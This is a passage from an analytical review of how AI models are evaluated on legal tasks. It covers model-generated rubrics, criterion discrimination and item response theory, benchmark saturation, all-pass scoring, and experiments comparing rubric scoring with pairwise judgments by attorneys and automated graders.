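In most comparisons where generated rubrics fell short, the model had no expert solution to work from. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) did provide one. Its essay set, KCL-Essay, has 169 questions from the Korean bar exam. A licensed attorney helped draft one sample rubric each for civil, criminal and public law. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote the criteria for each question from a sample rubric, the question and an expert's solution. The 2,739 criteria can be very specific, and one requires the answer to state that a damages claim expired on 1 May 2023.

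Three attorneys reviewed 744 of the criteria, or 27%, and corrected 13. Oh and colleagues considered this error rate low enough to leave the rest unreviewed. If the sample was typical, about 35 faulty criteria remain among the other 1,995. Each question has about 16 criteria, so an answer would usually lose about 6% of that question's points because of a single faulty one. The model did not have to set weights because the researchers divided each question's official points equally among its criteria, which means a minor date can count as much as the decisive legal issue.

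Two further checks are weaker evidence of the rubrics' quality than they seem. In one, the expert solutions scored 99.2%, but the model had derived the criteria from those same solutions. A rubric could pass this check even if it omitted half the important issues or failed every other defensible answer.

The researchers also had two groups of three attorneys score 41 answers. Gemini's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.8 overall and about 0.7 on the hardest questions. But the attorneys used the same generated criteria as Gemini, so the correlation shows how well Gemini applied the rubric. It does not show whether attorneys with their own rubrics would have ranked the answers in the same order.

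Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the criteria, graded the answers and also took the test, coming third of 31 models. There is little sign that writing the criteria and grading the answers helped it much, since it came fifth on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, which need no rubric.

### Is an expert's review enough?

Reviewing a draft is faster than writing a rubric from scratch but can still take a lot of time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, model-written drafts greatly sped up the work. Six people still spent about 150 hours on the rubrics, including two rounds of review. They fixed further problems after trying the rubrics on sample solutions.

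A reviewer can also approve a rubric that leaves out something important. The 13 corrections in KCL-Essay show that attorneys seldom objected to the criteria in front of them, but Oh and colleagues don't report how many criteria the attorneys thought were missing. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no text to correct, and on RubricBench they were among the models' main weaknesses. Seeing a finished list of criteria may also draw the reviewer towards it. Nagl cites evidence that second examiners are similarly drawn towards a grade they have already seen.

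*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has annotators write their own rubric and grade an answer with it before they see the automated rubric and score, so that these don't influence their judgment. A similar study in law could compare an attorney's independent rubric with a generated one, both before and after another attorney reviews the generated rubric. Nagl recommends these comparisons, along with testing a grader that has no rubric, and would measure wrong passes, wrong fails and the examiner's time.

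So far, the legal evidence mainly supports the claim that generated criteria read well, at least when the model has an expert's solution. There is less evidence that they rank answers as an expert would. *Rubricon* (2026) compares generated rubrics with expert ones on PRBench, which covers both law and finance, but agreement with an expert's rubric is only indirect evidence of agreement with an expert's ranking. Nagl considers it an open question whether review can close the gap at an acceptable cost.

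Until someone has tested this, a developer can at least make omissions and guesses easier to find. Nagl suggests that the model label each criterion as taken from the task, the solution or the examiner's notes, or as its own assumption. An attorney could write down the issues she expects before opening the draft rubric, then check the assumptions first.

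## Why do some rubrics fail to tell the strongest models apart?

A rubric can give all the leading models the same score even when every criterion in it is correct and important. A law firm couldn't use that rubric to choose between two of them. Such a rubric lacks discrimination, the ability to separate models by score, which depends on the models as much as on the criteria.

### What one criterion adds to a ranking

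A criterion's discrimination is its pass rate among strong models minus its pass rate among weak ones:

D = p(strong) − p(weak).

The table gives invented results for the change-of-control memo. Models A and B are strong, C and D are weak, and each criterion is worth one point.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the agreement's change-of-control provisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
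| Finds the consent requirement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sees that the consent clause may not cover this type of merger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Notices that a side letter changes the notice period | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the memo to two pages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |

Every model discusses the provisions and none notices the side letter, so these two criteria don't affect the ranking. Without them, the totals would be 2, 2, 1 and 1. The consent criterion has the highest possible discrimination, but it doesn't help choose between A and B, because both pass it. Only the merger criterion shows that A's legal analysis is better than B's, and the page limit cancels that advantage.

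Real legal criteria often separate answers poorly. Yang and colleagues had attorneys score documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality, then compared the scores on each criterion. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent documents earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Disagreement among the attorneys probably explains some of the reversals, since different attorneys usually scored the two documents. Most criteria did concern relevant qualities. In five rubrics that the researchers checked, 67 of 84 criteria matched a quality they had deliberately varied, usually completeness.

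### The two-parameter item response model

Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, describes how the chance of passing an item changes with ability. In its two-parameter model, model i satisfies criterion j with probability

Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination parameter, aⱼ, sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point. A criterion's information is a²P(1 − P). The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so more information makes the estimate more precise.

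The next table applies these formulas to two frontier models with abilities of 2 and 3. All the parameters are invented.

| Criterion | a | b | Pass rate at θ = 2 | Pass rate at θ = 3 | Information at θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the consent requirement | 2 | 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 0.027 |
| Sees that the clause may not cover this type of merger | 2 | 2.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 1.000 |
| "The analysis is thoughtful" | 0.3 | 2.5 | 46.3% | 53.7% | 0.023 |

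The merger criterion is about as useful for comparing these two models as 38 criteria like the one on consent. The vague criterion has the right difficulty, but a model's ability has little effect on whether it passes.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) explicitly assumes that a better answer is more likely to pass every criterion, and that the verdicts are independent once the answer's quality is fixed. Both assumptions can fail in legal tasks. The page limit in the first table violates the first, and a report that overlooks a whole contract violates the second because it will fail several criteria at once. If *a* equals 1 for every criterion, the formula becomes the simpler Rasch model, in which criteria differ only in difficulty.

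### Criteria that every strong model passes

Many criteria are too easy because they restate the task, such as checking that a model asked to review change-of-control provisions discusses them. Others give credit for mentioning a point without checking that the model gets it right. Both kinds can separate a model that follows instructions from one that doesn't, so they may look useful when an expert tries the rubric on a weak model.

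*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubric scores as most informative at low and medium quality and increasingly less informative near the top. It attributes this to experts choosing criteria by intuition about what makes an answer good, which doesn't reliably predict later results.

Rubrics also become outdated, because this year's models largely pass criteria that an expert wrote around the mistakes of last year's. The remedy is to try the rubric on current models and add criteria for what still distinguishes their answers, which works only if such differences exist. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared two cases. In role-play, a redesigned rubric widened the gap between the same two models, with the same grader and scenarios, so the problem had been the old rubric.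 In emotional support, one criterion was whether a model recognises signs of a crisis and directs the user to professional help. The leading models all did so, so rewording the criterion could not have separated them.

### Too few tasks, and saturation

A benchmark can also be too small to show a real difference in ability between two models. If a model scores s on n independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). Two scores usually count as distinguishable if they differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of their difference.

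In Vals AI's LegalBench ranking of 1 October 2026, the top three models scored 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions, reports that LegalBench has more than 90,000 questions. If Vals AI used 90,000, each score has a standard error of 0.11 points, and two scores must differ by about 0.30 points to be distinguishable. The top three are therefore tied, and the fourth model, at 87.40%, is clearly behind.

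That calculation is optimistic, because the questions belong to only 162 tasks and those within a task resemble each other. For predicting performance on other legal tasks, 162 is the more appropriate sample size, and the standard error could be as high as 2.5 points. The test then can't separate the leader from the model in 38th place, which scored 84.07%. (Both calculations treat the models' results as unrelated. Since all models answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could detect somewhat smaller gaps.)

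A benchmark is saturated, in the definition of Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated. They measure saturation with an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

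The numerator is the gap between the first and fifth models, and SE is the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Expert curation seemed to help, but keeping the test questions private made little difference.

The index depends heavily on how questions are counted. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, n, with its square root so that huge benchmarks don't look almost noiseless. LegalBench's 90,000 questions therefore count as 300, which gives it an index of 0.79, in the "high" band. With the full 90,000, the index would be practically zero, because the 1.3-point gap between first and fifth place is more than eight standard errors. When the researchers recalculated the index with the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks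 stayed in the same band out of five. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't be used to tell whether the remaining 11% of LegalBench consists of hard questions or faulty answer keys.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) can't tell the strongest models apart, even though their scores are far below 100%. On 5 November 2026, the best model fully answered 55.77% of the questions, the next three 55.29% each, and the fifth 54.81%. These gaps imply a test set of 208 questions, so the best model leads by one question. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the leader is statistically indistinguishable from each of the next 16 models.

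The number of criteria matters as well as the number of tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, Harvey's rubric for the main services agreement, the real task behind the invented memo, has only three criteria. Two good memos can easily tie on a rubric that short, because it covers few of the ways one could be better than the other.

### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

The way a benchmark combines its criteria can make the same answers look nearly perfect or mostly inadequate. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the best models meet well over 90% of the criteria but complete few tasks, because a task counts as complete only if the model meets every criterion.

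If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each of the 57 criteria for the change-of-control report, its chance of passing them all, and so completing the task, would be 0.93⁵⁷, or 1.6%. The next table compares predictions of this kind with published results on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. The predictions assume 60 criteria per task, roughly the average in the public set. The first two rows come from *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the others come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November.

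| Model | Tested by | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate if independent | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis | 91.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis | 93.6% | 1.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI | 94.6% | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| Muse Ember | Vals AI | 95.6% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | Vals AI | 95.7% | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI | 96.3% | 10.4% | 27.1% |

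The two firms used different software to run the agents and different graders, so their results aren't comparable. In Harvey's first results, in May 2026, the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks.

All the actual rates are far above the predictions, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks. This is partly because tasks differ in difficulty and rubric length, and partly because related criteria fail together, as when an agent misses a contract and then gets the total exposure wrong too. Gemini 4 Argon fails 3.7% of criteria, or about 2.2 per task. But 27% of its reports have no failures, so the rest average about three each. Most of the reports that count as failures are therefore close to complete.

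The concentration of failures can also reverse a ranking. Muse Ember satisfies slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max but completes more tasks, because its failures are concentrated in fewer reports. A firm that has a lawyer review every report might prefer Qwen 4 Max, which leaves slightly fewer gaps to fill. Muse Ember is the better choice for a firm that wants as many reports as possible to need no correction.

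All-pass rates also depend on rubric length. Legal Research Bench rubrics average 9.35 criteria. A model with an independent 93% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on about half of the questions, but on only 1.6% of tasks with 57 criteria. The gap between 55.8% on Legal Research Bench and 27.1% on Harvey's benchmark therefore isn't evidence that models find legal research easier than drafting reports.

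### Is all-pass scoring worth the noise?

Grupen and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful". Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it appears sound.

A biology benchmark gives a reason to distrust partial credit. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a program can check the final result of each task, and automated graders also scored each run with a rubric. Of 1,068 runs, 1,066 earned some rubric credit, but only 125 reached the right result. Successful runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric and unsuccessful ones 58.7%, so the rubric score was somewhat informative. But a client who saw only that score would have thought most of the failed runs were more than half right.

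The argument about the eight risks assumes that failing any criterion matters as much as missing a risk. Experts writing rubrics for Legal Research Bench are told to include only what a correct answer must contain. Harvey's rubrics also cover formatting choices. Under all-pass scoring, a misplaced heading fails the answer just as a missed consent does, even though the heading doesn't change the economics of the deal.

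A habit, such as how a model formats its reports, might explain some surprising results. Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 5% of the tasks in Vals AI's test and came 37th of 44, although its predecessor tied for second on Legal Research Bench. A model would score this badly either if it broke one common requirement in nearly every report or if its analysis had many gaps.

All-pass scoring also makes rankings noisier. With 120 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.1% has a standard error of 4.1 points, and the test can't reliably separate it from the models in the next ten places. To distinguish 27.1% from Muse Ember's 25.0%, Vals AI would need about 3,400 tasks, nearly three times as many as in Harvey's public set. At the bottom of Artificial Analysis's first ranking, 13 of the 28 models completed no task, so they tied on all-pass rate, though their criterion pass rates could still have ranked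 them.

A single bad criterion distorts scores far more under this rule than under a criterion pass rate. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria, out of roughly 7,200, from the private set before Vals AI's November run. They could have lowered a criterion pass rate by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but they could have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to complete. The effect is the same when an automated grader wrongly fails a criterion.

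A benchmark should publish both the all-pass rate and the criterion pass rate. If every criterion is essential, the all-pass rate is the better guide to whether work can be released without review. The criterion pass rate is usually better for detecting small differences between models.

A compromise would be to require only the essential criteria and give partial credit for the rest. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) offers a way to check whether ordinary weights already come close to this, by calculating the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. If the consent requirement is worth three of a memo's ten points, an answer that misses only that keeps 70%, which is too much if the client can't close the sale without consent.

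### Do negative points help?

Many rubrics deduct points for errors such as invented citations. In two experiments, these deductions made it harder to tell models apart, although they should make it easier if weak models make more errors.

Negative criteria, which deduct points, can lower a strong model's score without separating it any better from a weak one. Kulikov and colleagues found this when a program revised the prompts of Autodata, a system that writes training tasks with the help of a weak and a strong solver. The program removed all negative criteria from the rubrics because they often misfired in this way. It also capped each criterion's weight at 7 so that none could dominate the total. The experiment used questions about computer science papers. Because the program also changed several other instructions, the experiment doesn't show how much removing the negative criteria mattered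 on its own.

The evidence from law is more direct. Yang and colleagues recalculated their scores without deductions and counted how often the better quality level had the higher average score on a task.

| Comparison | Attorneys, with deductions | Attorneys, without | GPT-5.4, with deductions | GPT-5.4, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% | 63% | 50% | 73% |
| Excellent above good | 53% | 53% | 23% | 57% |
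| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 63% | 37% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, and the excellent documents ranked last.

Length may be the reason, since the excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones and the grader had more text in which to find fault. Some of those faults may have been real, because a longer document has more room for errors. But removing deductions hardly changed the attorneys' results, which suggests the problem was mainly how GPT-5.4 applied the negative criteria. With only 30 tasks, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

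Removing deductions is risky in law, because a model could then invent a clause in a memo without losing points. Artificial Analysis does the opposite in version 1.1 of its test and sets a task's score to zero if the report contains a material hallucination. The best models rarely trigger this rule. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, produced 0.03 material hallucinations per task at its medium setting. But if the grader wrongly flags a hallucination, the report now loses all its points instead of two or three, so the rule needs a more accurate grader than ordinary deductions do. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of graders, which should reduce the effect of one grader's mistake.

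### Testing a rubric on models of known order

Before release, LexRubric tested whether its benchmark could tell models apart. Lawyers and doctoral students wrote reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. Three Qwen3 models, with 4 billion, 14 billion and 235 billion parameters, then answered every question. Models from a single family differ less in training and style, so the largest should normally do best.

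The researchers flagged a question if the scores clearly reversed this order or barely differed. An AI agent with legal research tools looked for the cause, such as a vague or overly broad criterion, and tried to tell whether the rubric was flawed or the larger model had made a mistake. Legal experts had to approve every change. The researchers dropped questions that still separated the models poorly, leaving 649 in the final benchmark. Annotation cost about $154,000, or $177 for each question written and $237 for each one kept.

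This test catches criteria that reward the wrong thing, but it provides little evidence about whether a criterion can tell frontier models apart. Those models may all pass a criterion that separates a 4-billion-parameter model from a 235-billion-parameter one. To check, the developer would have to include the strongest models available, but their true order is usually unknown.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, don't need a known order, because they estimate ability and difficulty together from the results. Their method has three steps:

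1. Several automated graders apply a large pool of criteria to every system's answers, and a criterion stays only if the graders usually agree on it.
2. A program fits the two-parameter model to the majority verdicts.
3. The program builds the rubric one criterion at a time, always adding the one that contributes most information at levels of ability where the rubric so far has little.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on every answer. With three graders and ten systems, 25.5% of the criteria survived. At the same error rate, about 13% would survive with 15 systems, because each additional answer is another chance for a grader to make a mistake. The new filter tolerates occasional disagreement. On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, its strictest version raised the graders' agreement with people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

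The third step saves a lot of grading. On financial decision tasks, 49 selected criteria reproduced the reference ranking of 15 systems with a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131 criteria to do as well. On tasks that required reasoning from evidence, the numbers were 28 and 51. The researchers chose the criteria from one half of the pool and took the reference ranking from the other half, so the selected criteria weren't tested against a ranking they had helped produce.

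But most of the gain came from matching difficulty to the systems' abilities. In five of the six datasets, standard statistical tests favored the one-parameter model because there were too few systems to estimate a separate slope for each criterion. The method also can't detect differences that the criteria don't measure. On JudgmentBench it could separate only 9.8% of document pairs, so Chen, Sun and colleagues avoid a fine ranking there.

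### What selection can throw away

A criterion that every model passes may still be the one the client cares about most. If a developer removes the criterion that checks for the customer's right to terminate because all current models find it, the rubric can no longer detect a new model that misses it. The remaining score is a worse measure of how well a model does the job, since it leaves out the parts that all models do well. CalibratedRubric also weights the surviving criteria by information, so a criterion's weight reflects how well it separates the models, not how much a client would lose if the answer failed it.

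Negative discrimination is harder to interpret. CalibratedRubric discards criteria that better systems pass less often, and LexRubric flags questions on which the larger model scores lower. Such results usually point to a bad criterion, but stronger models could also have weaknesses, such as answering confidently where the law is unsettled. A criterion requiring the memo to acknowledge the uncertainty would then count against them, and the filter might remove evidence of a real fault. Similarly, the page limit in the first table hides A's better analysis, but a client who asked for two pages has reason to mark A down.

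A developer can avoid most of this loss by keeping two versions of the rubric. The full version, with weights set by experts, measures how much of the job a model does, and a selected subset ranks models with similar scores. An expert should read every criterion before the developer drops it from the subset, especially those with negative discrimination.

When the leading models satisfy every criterion that experts can think of, a grader can still compare their answers directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions the models had already answered correctly and found that pairwise comparison still gave some information about which model was more capable. The advantage shrank when more models had to solve a question for it to count as saturated. The stricter requirement removed questions that weaker models fail, on which strong and weak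 correct solutions are easiest to tell apart.

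## Do experts judge quality better by rubric or by comparing two answers?

An attorney may know at once which of two change-of-control memos she would rather send to a client, even if both get the same rubric score. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing on its own. Experts comparing two answers can also consider qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as persuasive force. But they may prefer a memo just because it is longer or better laid out.

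To find out which method works better, researchers need answers whose correct order they know without using either method. Court outcomes don't reliably provide that order, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model write documents at three levels of quality, and tested which method let attorneys recover the intended order.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

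The researchers, from Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey, used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, with rubrics written by Harvey's experts. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" in all six of these qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and careful handling of ambiguity. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic for junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions of each document, so the results don't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

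The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better one in each of the three pairs. Each attorney alternated between the methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Result | Comparing pairs | Scoring by rubric |
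|---|---|---|
| Correct individual choices | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

An individual choice counts as correct if the attorney prefers the document from the higher level or gives it more rubric points. A tied rubric score counts as half correct, so guessing gives 50%.

For the rank correlation, the researchers first pooled all the judgments on a task. With rubrics, they averaged the scores at each level. With comparisons, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength θ so that, for example,

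P(excellent beats good) = exp(θ_excellent) / (exp(θ_excellent) + exp(θ_good)).

They then measured the correlation between the resulting order of the three levels and the intended one. It is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0.

### Why one gap looks so much larger

The attorneys' advantage when comparing was only 13 percentage points per choice, but pooling magnifies it. Each pair of levels on a task received an average of 17 choices. If the choices are independent, the majority of 17 is correct about 93% of the time when each choice has a 66.9% chance of being correct, but only 64% of the time when each has a 54.2% chance. The actual results were similar, with the pooled comparisons putting the excellent documents above the intermediate ones on 97% of tasks and the average rubric scores doing so on 57%.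 The correlation also makes the gap look larger because it runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

As Yang and colleagues point out, even attorneys who are right only 51% of the time would reach a correlation close to 1 if there were enough of them. (The majority would need nearly 7,000 independent choices to be right 95% of the time.) The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the panel as a whole. By the standard of this experiment, a partner who asks one colleague to compare two memos would get a wrong answer about one time in three. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the documents.

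Pooling rubric scores helps only if the rubric favours the better documents on average. Otherwise, more scores give a more precise estimate of the wrong order. Scores on individual criteria were tied about three quarters of the time, which suggests that most criteria did little to separate the levels. The attorneys' total scores were spread widely over the available range, so this wasn't because every document earned nearly full marks.

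### Did the attorneys prefer better documents or longer ones?

In 99.3% of the pairs, the document from the higher level was also the longer one. An attorney who always picked the longer document would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time, so the attorneys didn't follow that rule. They may still have leaned towards length, especially at under two minutes per pair. A typical set of three documents had an estimated 4,500 words, based on the published length ratios and word counts. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 18 minutes, but the attorneys typically spent about 6 minutes on three comparisons and 14 on three rubric scores. They probably skimmed under both methods, but more so when comparing.

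Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to exceed it by as many words as it had previously fallen short. For example, a 1,000-word memo paired with an excellent 2,000-word memo would become about 3,000 words long. The share of pairs in which the attorneys preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

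To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that the effects of all other differences stayed the same:

before = 50% + Q + L, after = 50% + Q − L.

Here L is the part of the preference associated with length, and Q is the rest. L is 13.3 points and Q is 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

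The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the longer version of the weak memo contained more useful analysis, the attorneys had good reason to prefer it, and the calculation overstates the effect of length. If the extra words were padding that annoyed the attorneys, the calculation understates it.

The model predicts that attorneys would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were the same length, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up covered only some of the pairs and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. But they suggest that comparison might lose much of its advantage at equal lengths.

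Comparing answers instead of scoring them also helped the most senior attorneys least. Those with at least 20 years' experience chose correctly 55.7% of the time when comparing and 50.6% when scoring, while those with four to seven years' experience chose correctly 74.3% and 55.5% of the time. Senior attorneys may be less impressed by length, or their idea of a good memo may differ from the one in the prompt. The pattern could also be chance, since there were only seven senior attorneys.

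All eight automated graders tested did better with comparisons too. Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 89.0% of the time when comparing answers and 46.5% when scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 59.9% and 42.7% of the time, and its rubric result was poor partly because of deductions. Automated graders can also respond to appearances. A statistical model using only features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings scored 0.75 at predicting GPT-5.4-mini's choices and 0.67 at predicting the attorneys' choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

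### Were the rubrics a fair test?

When a rubric gives two memos the same score, the tie may be correct. The same model wrote the memos at all three levels from the same ten passages of the source documents, so they probably contained many of the same facts. If all three include the consent requirement, a criterion that checks for it should produce a tie. Nagl similarly objects that the prompts changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, a difference that rubrics are good at detecting.

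Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with documents that were strong in some of the six qualities and weaker in others. GPT-5.4 still did better when comparing, at 58% against 45%. But no attorney judged these documents. The experiment also didn't include the hardest case for comparison, in which a polished memo that omits a decisive issue is paired with a plain one that covers it.

The rubrics themselves may also have been poor, or aimed at other qualities. They had between 2 and 26 criteria, and according to Nagl nobody had validated them against graded answers. The rubrics did better in litigation, with a rank correlation of 0.43, than in transactional work, where it was −0.09. With so few tasks, this difference could be chance, or it might mean that some of the rubrics were much better than others. The experiment therefore shows only that comparison beat these rubrics at recovering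 this order. The documents are public, so other researchers can write new rubrics and see how much of the gap remains.

On RubricBench, by contrast, human rubrics greatly improved automated graders' choices, but in many of its pairs the worse answer looked better. In JudgmentBench, the better document nearly always looked more thorough. A rubric is probably most useful when the worse answer looks better.

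### What a ranking leaves out

A comparison has no absolute standard. An attorney can say which of two memos is better even if both miss a consent requirement and the client shouldn't rely on either. A student who ranks 40th out of 60 doesn't learn whether their exam deserves a pass, and the same exam could rank 20th in a weaker year. A rubric can set a standard in advance and show the student which points were missing. It also lets a second examiner check each finding. Nagl therefore considers comparison better suited to ranking models than to grading exams, where German law entitles candidates to be told the essential reasons for their grade.

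Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, tested comparison on real law exams in Norway. Nine examiners each made 90 comparisons between papers, drawn from 107 in tax law and climate law that had already been graded. The rankings were reliable, at 0.85 for tax law and 0.89 for climate law. Course coordinators then divided the rankings into grades. Over 90% of papers were within one grade of their original result, but fewer than half received the same grade.

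The disagreements suggest that examiners rewarded presentation. One tax law paper rose from a C to an A, but two experts who regraded it gave it a strong D and a weak C. They found its structure almost schematic but its reasoning superficial. Of the 25 papers that fell by one grade, 17 read poorly. Two of the climate law examiners typically took only 18 to 24 seconds per comparison, and some examiners admitted they hadn't read the papers in full.

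In tax law, turning the ranking into grades took the coordinator nearly ten hours, and the results depended heavily on where the grade boundaries were set. With the chosen boundaries, the share of papers that lost a grade was 12.5 percentage points higher than the share that gained one. Moving each boundary two places in one direction would have made the share that gained a grade 6.3 points higher instead.

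Comparison saves less time when there are many documents. JudgmentBench needed three comparisons for three documents, but a meta-analysis cited by Egelandsdal and Færstad found that a reliability above 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script. Since each comparison covers two memos, 20 memos would need 100 to 140 comparisons, or 3.2 to 4.5 hours at the speed of the JudgmentBench attorneys. Scoring each memo once by rubric would take 1.6 hours. However, agreement between the attorneys' rubric scores was only 0.442. If this is treated as the reliability of one grader, reaching 0.70 would take three scores per memo, or 4.7 hours. At equal reliability, the two methods would take about the same time.

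Nagl cites evidence that automated graders comparing two answers are also influenced by the order in which the answers appear, and that they favour longer answers. A developer can present each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position, but length is harder to correct for because longer answers are often better. Salinas et al. (2026) had law professors compare answers to legal questions, and recorded features such as length, structure and confidence of tone to estimate how much of the professors' preferences these explained. In contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no bias towards long answers, or towards models from the grader's own family, when automated graders marked exams against a rubric. However, Nagl reports that comparison is less vulnerable than absolute scoring to phrases designed to raise any answer's score.

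Whether a model meets a rubric's absolute standard still depends on which grader applies it. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, three automated graders ranked the results in nearly the same order. But two of them scored two of the nine models at or above the rubric's mark of 8, while the third scored none that high. Such scores can support a claim that one model is better than another, but not that it is good enough.

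### Comparison with a rubric on US law exams

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 regrade 205 student scripts from final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations at leading US law schools. With the professor's rubric, its scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the exam, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without detailed guidance. GPT-5 also compared scripts in pairs using the rubric, but according to Nagl this added nothing to ordinary rubric grading.

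This result contradicts JudgmentBench less than it seems to, because the studies measured success differently. Cope and colleagues measured how closely GPT-5's grades matched those of a professor whose rubric it had received. If comparing answers revealed a strength that the rubric omitted, GPT-5's grades would have moved away from the professor's and looked worse. In JudgmentBench, a method scored well if it detected the differences that the prompts created, including differences in length. Each measure may have favoured the method that did well on it.

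The students' exam answers also probably differed more in substance than Claude's documents did, which gives a grader using a rubric more differences to find. But Eric Posner, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a detailed rubric constrains the grader's judgment when a student gives a creative or unexpected answer.

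### Combining the two methods

A grader can use a rubric to decide what to look for and still compare two answers directly. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) has an automated grader judge both answers on every criterion before it derives a preference. With two memos, this would show that one won because it found the consent requirement, while a preference alone would not. Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons of legal answers in which graders give a reason for each criterion. The Norwegian tax law examiners wrote a brief overall reason for each choice and took much longer than their colleagues in climate law. Four of the six largest disagreements with the original grades were still in tax law. The tax papers were also longer, so the study can't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

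Comparing answers during training can require many more judgments than scoring them. Grading k answers to a task takes k scores or up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so eight answers need 8 scores or up to 28 comparisons. Small models can also fail to produce usable comparisons. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters received a rubric and had to pick the better of two science answers. Over a quarter of its outputs were unusable, and the rest agreed with GPT-4o 67% of the time.

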